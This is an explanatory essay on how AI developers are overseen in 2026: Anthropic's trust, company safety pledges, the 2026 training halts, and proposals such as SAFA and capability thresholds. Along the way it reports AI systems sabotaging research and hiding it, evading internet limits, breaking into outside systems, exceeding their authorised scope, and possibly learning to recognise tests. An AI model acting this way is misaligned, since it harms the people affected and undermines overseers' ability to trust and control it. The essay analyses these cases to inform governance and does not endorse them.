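In this invented case, the trust wants to stop a release that the founders and most of the staff support. Anthropic plans to release a model on Friday, March 19, 2027. On Monday, March 8, one of the trust's directors tells the trustees that the model sabotaged research in several tests and hid what it had done. The founders know about the tests and believe new safeguards have solved the problem.

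The trustees first ask the chief executive to wait, and on Wednesday he refuses. They cannot overrule him, so they ask their four directors to call a board meeting, which takes place on Thursday. If all four vote to delay the release, they outvote the other three directors, three days after the trustees heard of the danger. If the chief executive ignores the decision, the same majority can dismiss him.

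But one of the four finds the founders' explanation convincing, and the motion fails. On Friday, March 12, the trustees remove him, assuming their rules let them act that quickly. That leaves the board split three to three, so a second motion would fail too. The release is still on schedule because it never needed the board's approval. The trustees have one week to find someone willing to join the board of a $1.5 trillion company in the middle of a public fight. They will probably be too late if they start looking only now. With a candidate already lined up, they can fill the seat on Tuesday, March 16, and the board can stop the release on Wednesday. Anthropic must announce the removal by Thursday.

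The founders cannot dismiss the trust's directors with their 50.1%, but they can ask the employees to help them overrule the trust. If this takes a shareholder meeting, Delaware law requires at least ten days' notice, and federal rules on documents for shareholders usually add several weeks, which would extend the delay to about mid-April. The founders could also ask a Delaware court to rule that the new director's appointment was invalid. The court handles such cases quickly, but a ruling would still take weeks. Judges often forbid a company to act outside its ordinary business while they decide, and the two sides would argue over whether releasing a model is ordinary business for Anthropic.

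The staff can act much faster than a court. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, and OpenAI's staff organised against their board in a weekend. If Anthropic's researchers threaten on March 18 to leave for a rival, the trust's directors may have to give in by the following Monday, even though they would still have weeks of legal authority left. They have one advantage over OpenAI's directors, because they have asked for a delay and have not dismissed anyone. Employees may accept a three-week wait if they can see the test results themselves, especially since many joined Anthropic for its reputation for safety.

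The trust would find it harder to oversee a model that Anthropic meant to use only for its own research. thezvi reports that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Halting that work would hurt the founders more than delaying a product would. The trustees would also have no release date to alert them, and might hear about the tests only after the model had helped train its successor.

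## Company promises and trusted insiders under pressure

A developer can also try to stay safe without an independent body, by writing down in advance what it will refuse to do or by relying on a respected person in a senior job to object at the right moment. Either is quicker to arrange than DeepMind's board or Anthropic's trust, and neither requires an owner to give up control. But the company still makes the final decision, so safety depends on what it does when keeping a promise or heeding an objection goes against its interests.

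### When a promise is credible

A company's promise is credible only while breaking it would cost more than keeping it, and both costs can change. Suppose a small developer promises to pause for three months if a model looks dangerous. The pause would cost it $100 million, while breaking the promise would cost $1 billion in lost customers, staff and goodwill, so it would pause. Three years later the developer is fifty times as large, and the same pause would cost $5 billion. If breaking the promise would still cost $1 billion, the developer would now gain by breaking it, even if its founders were sincere when they made it.

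A company can make its promise more credible by putting it in a contract that someone else can enforce, by handing money to a third party, or by letting outsiders judge when the promise requires it to act. Precise wording also helps, because people have to recognise a breach before they can punish it. A promise is less credible if the company can rewrite it at will, because the company can then change the terms instead of breaking them.

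### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety framework, in September 2023. The policy set out "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping to make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

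The policy had some effect. Anthropic (2026) says it led the company to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, which it switched on in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of the policy's first version.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the commitment to pause. It gave these reasons:

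- **Unclear thresholds.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that evidence of danger would persuade governments to make every developer take precautions. Washington had instead become more interested in competitiveness and growth.
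- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** The policy's highest levels might have required protection against the best state hackers, which a RAND report calls "currently not possible".

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Mint's *Guardrails off for Anthropic*. He has a point if a less careful developer would take the lead. But competitors were always likely to be close behind when a pause became necessary, and the promise was most useful in that situation.

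The promise had also been weaker than many people believed. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned in the text that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. The employee accepts that Anthropic had given the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company. If both are right, Anthropic earned trust for a commitment it had kept the right to withdraw.

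Version 3.0 relies more on public disclosure. Anthropic must publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances. It must also publish a roadmap of safety goals. The company calls these goals nonbinding and grades its own progress on them. The policy separately lists what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects that the company has basically given up on hard barriers to release and will rely on arguments it finds reasonable.

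The softer goals have produced results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons filters on October 6, almost three months early. But that goal required good engineering and didn't require delaying a model, so meeting it shows little about how Anthropic would treat a goal that required a delay. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce a framework on the pace of development by that date, which may be a harder test.

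In the same week that it dropped the pause, Anthropic kept another promise under government pressure. Its contract with the Pentagon ruled out using its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave it until that Friday to remove the restrictions or risk losing a $200 million contract and being put on a government blacklist. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. Mint reports that a source denied any link between the dispute and the change of safety policy.

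Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon were in several ways easier to keep than a promise to pause training. They covered two specific uses and were written into a signed contract, and everyone could see whether Anthropic gave in. Refusing to drop them put revenue at risk, whereas Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers during a long pause.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computers

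In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work on keeping superintelligence under human control. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the work. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved their team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do. That month Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power.

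The 20% figure made OpenAI's promise look more precise than it was. It applied only to the computers OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's total computing power tripled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than 1% of the total by July 2026. The promise also left unclear whether the team should get the full amount each year or a quarter of it. OpenAI published no accounts that would have settled this, and nobody outside the company had a right to the computers.

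Meta made a firmer promise to its Oversight Board by putting $130 million into an irrevocable trust. A developer could do something similar by paying a cloud company in advance for computing that only an outside safety group may use. The developer could not get the money back if it changed its mind.

### Google's pledge on weapons

In 2018, after employees protested against a military contract called Project Maven, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. The pledge initially limited Google's business. That year, the company withdrew from the bidding for a $10 billion Pentagon cloud contract, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its new principles.

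Google removed the list on February 4, 2025. Hassabis, whose company had made a ban on military use a condition of its 2014 sale, signed the announcement with one other executive. They argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together. Hassabis later said that the world had become much more dangerous and that nobody could take the success of democratic values for granted.

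He also said that nothing had changed about Google's principles, because they had always been based on benefits substantially outweighing the risk of harm. But the revision made Google's conduct much harder to check. Under the old list, an outsider who found Google building a weapon could show that it had broken its word, whereas now they would have to know what Google considered before they could show that it had weighed the benefits and risks wrongly.

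### Why Hassabis preferred a seat at the table

By then Hassabis had stopped believing in the kind of arrangement DeepMind had sought from Google. He told his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, that an oversight board would probably make the wrong choice "when it came to the crunch". He thought a charter would be no better, since people who set firm limits years in advance will probably set the wrong ones. So he worked to earn the trust of Google's leaders, so that he would have a say when a safety problem came up.

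The evidence supports much of this. OpenAI's board used its strongest power in 2023 when it fired the CEO, but he was reinstated within five days. Anthropic's thresholds turned out to be too vague to settle whether a model was dangerous, as Hassabis would have expected. Someone who works with a model every day can also respond to a danger that nobody foresaw, and colleagues who would ignore an outsider may listen to someone who has helped them succeed.

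However, an insider faces the same pressure as a board, and he usually owns shares in the company and has close friends among the people he must oppose. He has no binding vote, and if he loses an argument in private, the public doesn't learn about it. Hassabis reached his view after Google had refused him an independent structure, when personal influence was the main option he had left. He may still be right, but his argument needs an example of influence changing an expensive decision.

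### Google's agreement with the Pentagon

In April 2026 Google allowed the Defense Department to use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. Under the contract, the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The contract also gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions and requires it to help adjust safety settings at the government's request.

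Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, had spent about two months trying to prevent such a deal. He first turned to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. Dean, Hassabis and DeepMind had all signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed their red lines. Dean publicly backed Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, which was unusual for a Google executive, but Turner doubts that Dean ever threatened to leave Google.

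Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal for a review panel of seven senior employees. The panel could only have advised Google and delayed a contract for at most ten days, but Google would have had to tell its AI staff once a year about each time it had overruled the panel. On April 1 he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who asked him to have two senior policy employees evaluate it. Turner says they left his messages unanswered or passed him on to their staff, who liked the idea but expected a reply to take months. Google signed before anyone gave him an assessment.

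About 600 employees signed a letter to Pichai opposing the deal. Nolan reports that they signed after the agreement, while Turner remembers signing just before it. Turner, who resigned in June, gives a one-sided account that leaves out most of what people told him privately, so Dean or Hassabis may have argued against the deal without his knowledge. Any objections they raised may have kept out worse terms, but if they argued for binding limits, they didn't get them.

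Google said that giving the government access to its commercial models under standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements, so a refusal by Google would not have left the Pentagon without AI. Refusing might also have brought Google the same punishment Anthropic received. The contract also has a democratic argument in its favor, since elected governments are supposed to decide how armed forces fight, and many people would not want a technology company to have a veto. Turner answers that a lawful use can still be terrible, and that Google could have refused particular uses and still worked with the government.

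Two months earlier, in February, Google had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice control for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially cited a lack of resources. Insiders can therefore sometimes stop a military project. The reviewers could assess this one because they knew what it was for. When an agreement covers every lawful purpose and the work runs on networks that Google may be unable to see, they will often not know enough to object.

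### What staff can threaten

Hassabis and Dean had influence partly because Google feared losing them. Turner planned with this in mind. He thought one irreplaceable person would be harder to buy off than a group, because Google could offer some of the group large bonuses and leave the rest wondering who would still resign. In the end, he knew of only one other person who left over the agreement.

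Many more people left DeepMind in 2026 for other reasons. Nolan describes researchers who were tired of being behind in the AI race, or who wanted shares in rivals that were about to go public. Google therefore had more reason to fear losing staff by being slow than by being careless. In May, a group of DeepMind's London employees launched a union bid to try to make their influence last. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily, but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service.

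In August, both insiders Turner had approached gave up their jobs. Dean left to start a company in which Google will invest. If Google had adopted Turner's panel, the person meant to appoint its members would have left after about four months. Hassabis handed over the daily running of DeepMind and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. According to Axios, he told staff that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time to focus on the big picture and influence what came next.

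Google called this an expanded role, and Hassabis may be right that he can do more good by advising Pichai than by managing a large laboratory. But one DeepMind engineer told Nolan that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over the daily work, called for "absolute intention and velocity" in his memo to staff. Hassabis had given up an oversight board in favour of a say in the company's decisions, and he had fewer formal powers by the time he thought AGI was near.

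### The halts of 2026

Developers do sometimes restrain themselves. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped valuable work, and no outsider is known to have ordered them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the company's August halts. The Associated Press and the Press Trust of India reported the September pause, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic described its summer measures in an August 31 post.

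| What stopped | Trigger | Who decided | How long | What ended it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: a test of its agents, July | The agents crashed an internal server | OpenAI | Three days | OpenAI resumed the test | A few days of work |
| OpenAI: training to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run, August | The attack on Hugging Face and concern about Astra's hacking skills | OpenAI | Two weeks for the first; until August 28 for the large run | OpenAI restarted under tighter controls | Delay to its largest run |
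| OpenAI: training, testing and tool use with its most capable models, September | An agent in training got around limits on its internet access | OpenAI | Open-ended | OpenAI's own confidence in new safeguards | A competitive disadvantage, which OpenAI accepted |
| OpenAI: the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests | OpenAI | Shelved | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 | A missed release |
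| Anthropic: outside hacking tests and riskier training environments, summer | Its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests | Anthropic | Several weeks for the training environments | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic: general release of new frontier models, and training of the next one, November | A decision to require better security and alignment | Anthropic | At least six weeks for training; open-ended for releases | Training is due to start in January | "Costly delays", in Amodei's words |

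OpenAI's September pause came after its agents had done something it had not allowed, but the reports link it to different incidents. The Press Trust of India cites the agent that got around its internet limits on September 20, while the Associated Press cites earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites.

The strongest evidence for voluntary restraint is Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model by six weeks while competitors went ahead. Nine months earlier, Kaplan had said that it made no sense to stop in those circumstances, and the company's shares had begun trading eleven days before the decision. In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was very substantial when American frontier developers are rarely more than a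 few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, it gave up about half of it.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company is also moving technical staff to safety and security work. The company will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for AI research. This wait partly fills the gap left by vetoes that cover only releases, because it gives someone time to object before a model helps build its successor. But the trustees would still need to hear about a bad test result early in those two weeks.

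No one has published a figure for what the delay will cost. Anthropic has to keep paying for its computers, but it can use them for other work. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news. Investors may have thought that a short delay would cost less than an accident, or that the stricter rules for every developer that Amodei called for at the same time would benefit Anthropic. They might respond differently to an indefinite delay while a rival took Anthropic's customers.

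### Who ordered them, and when

No oversight body is known to have ordered any of these halts. The closest examples are the two earlier delays that OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee requested. Accounts of Anthropic's halts do not mention its trust. Either body may have pressed for a stop in private, or the executives may have acted before anyone had to ask.

Most of the halts also came too late to prevent the harm that prompted them. thezvi emphasises in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI noticed its agents' message board only after the attack on Hugging Face. The three-day stop in July came early enough to prevent the attack, but OpenAI restarted the test without understanding what its agents were doing. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had been breaking into other organisations' systems since April.

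OpenAI did better with GPT-6.1 Astra, because it found the problem in its own tests and kept the model from the public. Anthropic's November delay also came before any known harm from the model, which did not yet exist. Both times, the company knew about a weakness and chose to wait. In the summer the companies mostly did not know, so a firmer promise or a braver executive would not have stopped the tests in time unless someone had also been watching the agents more closely.

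Anthropic will have to decide again in January. It set the higher standard for its next model, and it will also judge whether its security and alignment work meets that standard. If the work is unfinished after six weeks and a rival has just released a better model, Amodei will have to choose between a longer delay and a lower standard, and no published commitment obliges him to choose the delay.

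## Common rules among rival developers

Amodei's decision in January would be much easier if his rivals had to wait as well. Boards, trusts and promises each restrain one company, which may fall behind by obeying them. If rivalry defeats oversight inside one company, all developers need to be bound by common rules. OpenAI complained in its November post on superintelligence that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

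In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, such a rule would not have to be very strict. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.4 without a rule. If an inspector stopped both teams from going below a minimum level, m, the second team could not overtake a leader whose level was below m + 0.2, because it has to be at least 0.2 less safe than the leader to win. With a minimum of 0.5, the leader can choose almost 0.7, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to about 30%. With a minimum of 0.8, the leader can take nearly full precautions. A leader has little reason to accept the rule alone, because the second team could still win by being less safe. The calculation assumes perfect inspection, which nobody has offered.

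Merging the developers into one programme would end the rivalry altogether, whereas common rules leave them separate and forbid some ways of competing. By December 2026 there were four main forms:

| Form | Who sets the rule | Who inspects | What happens to a violator | Who is outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The White House and the companies that signed | An auditor hired by each company | No legal penalty | Everyone who did not sign |
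| Industry authority | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Certified auditors, perhaps also the authority | Undecided | Meta and many open-model developers, at least at first |
| Hassabis's standards body | A public-private body under federal supervision | The body itself | Nothing while review is voluntary | Developers of less capable models |
| Binding law, such as the EU's | Legislators | Public officials or experts they appoint | Fines, or removal of the model from the market | Models that developers keep off that market |

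### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis had stopped believing in an oversight board for a single company, but in July 2026 he proposed an outside body for the whole industry. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms and is funded mainly by their fees. FINRA's power comes from federal law, which generally requires firms that sell securities to the public to be members, so expulsion can put a firm out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling one firm before the SEC could review the case.

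Business Standard reports that under the AI version, developers would share "Frontier-class" models, those above certain capability thresholds, for review up to 30 days before release. Sharing would be voluntary at first, though Hassabis suggested that it could later become mandatory. Reviewers would test for hacking, biological threats and attempts by AI agents to get around their safeguards, and would update the tests every quarter. The framework would cover foreign and open models but exempt less capable models from start-ups and universities.

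Thirty days is a short time for a review, given that METR spent 11 weeks assessing how fast Anthropic's research was moving. A review just before release also comes late. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such a review could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. While only the developer's own staff are using a misaligned model, it might also sabotage its successor.

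### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In September OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea for an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

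The companies had first wanted federal supervision. 李 writes in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of the report, that White House staff had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator, but the plan stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

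SAFA would support outside tests before release, set rules for reporting incidents, certify auditors and spell out how developers should keep their earlier voluntary promises. Its planners had not settled whether it should test models itself, since a US government centre already does some of this. They considered Paul Christiano and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, as scientific advisers. Both know the subject well, but Christiano would be helping to set rules for a company he already oversees.

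Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that the companies had not set out the enforcement powers of the proposed authority (SAFA). Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, and that SAFA has no such oversight. This is a serious defect because a company could leave SAFA as soon as it failed a test and keep selling its models. SAFA could still be useful if insurers or large customers insisted on its certificates. A common format for incident reports would also help, since different companies' reports are hard to compare. There was no public sign that SAFA had launched by early December 2026.

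### Evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called for slowing AI progress enough for safety work to keep up. He proposed first placing independent evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's. Coordination between companies, and then between countries, would follow. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

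Anthropic has partly carried this out. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Accenture is a questionable choice of evaluator. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses. METR is more independent, but its team is small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the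 security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, and that METR's six would have to read all the internal reports while designing their own tests.

The four groups that OpenAI agreed to admit in November are METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls them credible partners but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He hopes OpenAI will treat this first phase as a step towards that access.

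Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. That autumn OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak.

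The main failing in the summer of 2026 was how little outsiders knew, and embedded evaluators could greatly improve that. Neither company is known to have given them the power to stop anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the effort may achieve little if the findings have little influence on development decisions.

### The White House accord

On September 29 Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they called "morally binding". It encourages companies to put internal controls on training, assign a team to prevent unintended break-ins by their models, and hire an outside auditor who reports to an independent committee. Görgen (2026) reports in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that Zuckerberg said this committee is each company's own board. No public authority receives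 the auditor's reports or can punish a company for ignoring them. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that broke the agreement, but did not say what they would be.

At OpenAI, the auditor would report to directors who also want the company to succeed and could keep an unwelcome report private. The accord is better than nothing, mainly because it includes companies such as Meta and Nvidia that have stayed out of other arrangements.

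On December 3, officials met six of the companies to set dates. The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Each will also "aim" to have a board committee review compliance by that date. These deadlines will at least let the public see which companies miss them.

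### Laws that bind

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, applies to a developer whether or not it agrees. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model, require a developer to restrict or withdraw it, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion. The power to remove a model from a large market is probably a stronger deterrent, since a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1% would cost its shareholders about $12.5 billion.

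Illinois's audit law requires frontier developers to undergo outside audits, which are voluntary under the accord and can be ended by the company. The state can learn of a danger from an audit, but the audit does not by itself stop a model. Like a veto over releases, the European law can miss models that developers never release, because it applies mainly to models they put on the EU market.

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed a federal law to close this gap. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, the government could block models it judged unsafe, and developers would have to meet safety thresholds before going further and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop the next one. thezvi notes that Amodei wants these rules to be a minimum and opposes a federal law that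 would broadly override state laws.

*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's ideas have been received coldly outside Anthropic. They may do better after January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. But some Democrats want much stricter rules than Amodei does. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligence. Amodei responds that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he thinks developers can build it safely.

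### OpenAI's capability thresholds

While Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly developers use a new model, OpenAI has proposed limiting how capable the model may become. In the November post, Altman and Brockman suggest "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which could rise as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They want many companies to succeed under shared standards, so that none loses by being cautious, and they reject "a race in which one company should emerge as the sole winner".

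They would measure capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its log-perplexity is the average of −ln p over the passage, where p is the probability it gave to each actual token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that gives every actual token a probability of 50% has a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens, and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

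Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, makes the case for the measure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's abilities come from this training in prediction, and that later training mainly brings them out. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives some of the values he published. The middle column converts them into a typical probability for the correct token, on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

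| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI has seen or expects |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that OpenAI cannot yet name |

One advantage of perplexity is that developers can estimate it before a large training run. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final score from much smaller models. An inspector could therefore ask a developer to show its safeguards before the run begins, much earlier than under Hassabis's plan. Altman and Brockman would require progress on monitoring for the first threshold, because more capable models have become harder to monitor. Developers currently monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Pachocki mentions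 a successor to this method.

Perplexity would be difficult to standardise. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage, giving a total −ln p of 80. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 50, the first averages 0.8 per token and the second 1.6, although they predict the passage equally well. Inspectors would have to use a common unit, such as the score per character, and keep the test text secret so that nobody could train on it. They would also have to guard against developers deliberately scoring badly, since a company close to the limit would gain by looking less capable. Two models with the same perplexity can also differ greatly in what they can do, because of later training and tools. OpenAI accepts part of this and would use perplexity alongside other tests.

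The race models suggest that publishing the scores could either help companies restrain each other or make a close rival speed up. The scores would help most if the companies had already agreed to a limit, but OpenAI's post specifies neither a numerical limit nor who would enforce it.

### Sceptics and smaller rivals

Huang rejects the fear behind all these proposals. He says the idea that AI could destroy humanity "is not grounded on science" and that predicting it is irresponsible. He and Zuckerberg have also questioned the need for new regulation. If they are right, common rules would delay useful medicines and products to prevent an unlikely disaster. Nobody can prove them wrong, but the proposals do not depend entirely on the risk of extinction. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and break-ins of that kind can justify a test requirement even if superintelligence is far away.

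Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accepts that AI needs guardrails but accuses the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He objects to who writes the rules, and compliance costs support his objection. A $10 million review would take 0.02% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but 5% if it were $200 million. Hassabis would protect small firms by exempting models below the frontier. That would not help a small firm about to reach the frontier, and the largest companies would have an interest in setting the threshold at that point. An agency that had to approve each rule, as the SEC does for FINRA, could reject one that mainly kept competitors out. It could also give the public a say. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down.

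Developers of open models have a similar grievance. 李 reports that some people in the industry fear SAFA would shut these developers out of setting standards. Leaving them out would also weaken the rules. If closed developers worked at half speed and open ones did not slow down, the open developers would close a three-month gap, like that of October 2025, in about six months. Under the SAFA plan, the standards would apply to open developers once their models were capable enough. They would have to meet the standards before release, since nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

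### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they sell, and an agreement to delay new models could look very much like that. The companies have called this the biggest obstacle to coordination on safety. The accord approves regular meetings at which the companies "establish standards and best practices", which Austin compares to a soft antitrust waiver. The waiver is weak because the accord cannot change the statute, so states and private companies could still sue. Trump had threatened AI companies with criminal and regulatory action if they tried to slow development, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, was investigating several of the signatories.

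A standard for testing models is much easier to defend under antitrust law than an agreement on how fast to release them. To protect such an agreement, Congress could pass an exemption or put the standards body under an agency. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchange members could fix their commissions without breaking antitrust law because the SEC supervised the rates. Government supervision, which SAFA lacks, would therefore help it defend against lawsuits as well as enforce its rules.

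### Developers abroad

A national rule could let foreign developers catch up, and a delay of 60 to 90 days is long compared with a lead of a few months. Amodei would address this by combining domestic rules with strict controls on sales of chips and chip-making machines to China, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). He would also stop China from using data centres remotely and do more to prevent the theft of models. These measures could lengthen the American lead, but DeepSeek's success shows that developers can do a great deal with fewer chips. The measures also require help from other governments, and The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports opposition in the Netherlands, where ASML makes its machines.

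Countries have begun making agreements without the United States and China, the two that matter most. In November six governments, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere, backed the Paris call for AI safety and security. The companies promised to allow some independent tests, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the promises. Britain wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of willing regulators. Such a coalition could influence outsiders by closing its markets to untested models, as the EU can already do. It could not stop a state from developing a model in secret.

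### After a failed test

The proposals are much more detailed about how to test a model than about what to do when it fails. If reviewers found on day 20 of a 30-day review that a model hides its mistakes from its supervisors, the developer could still release it on day 30 under Hassabis's voluntary scheme. SAFA could perhaps withhold a certificate. Under Amodei's law, the government could block the release, but the model would still exist. The developer might want to use it for research, a thief could steal it, and a rival might soon build one with the same fault.

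Supporters can reasonably answer that regulators do not need to know the remedy for every fault in advance. Aircraft inspectors can keep a faulty plane grounded while its manufacturer repairs it, and they know roughly what a repaired plane looks like. An AI rule would need to specify who may use a failed model in the meantime, how the developer must guard it, and whether other developers get a warning. Someone would also have to decide when the model has passed. After further training, it may pass because the developer has corrected the fault or because it has learned to recognise the test. Inspectors who see only the final model may be unable to tell which, so they would also need the training records.
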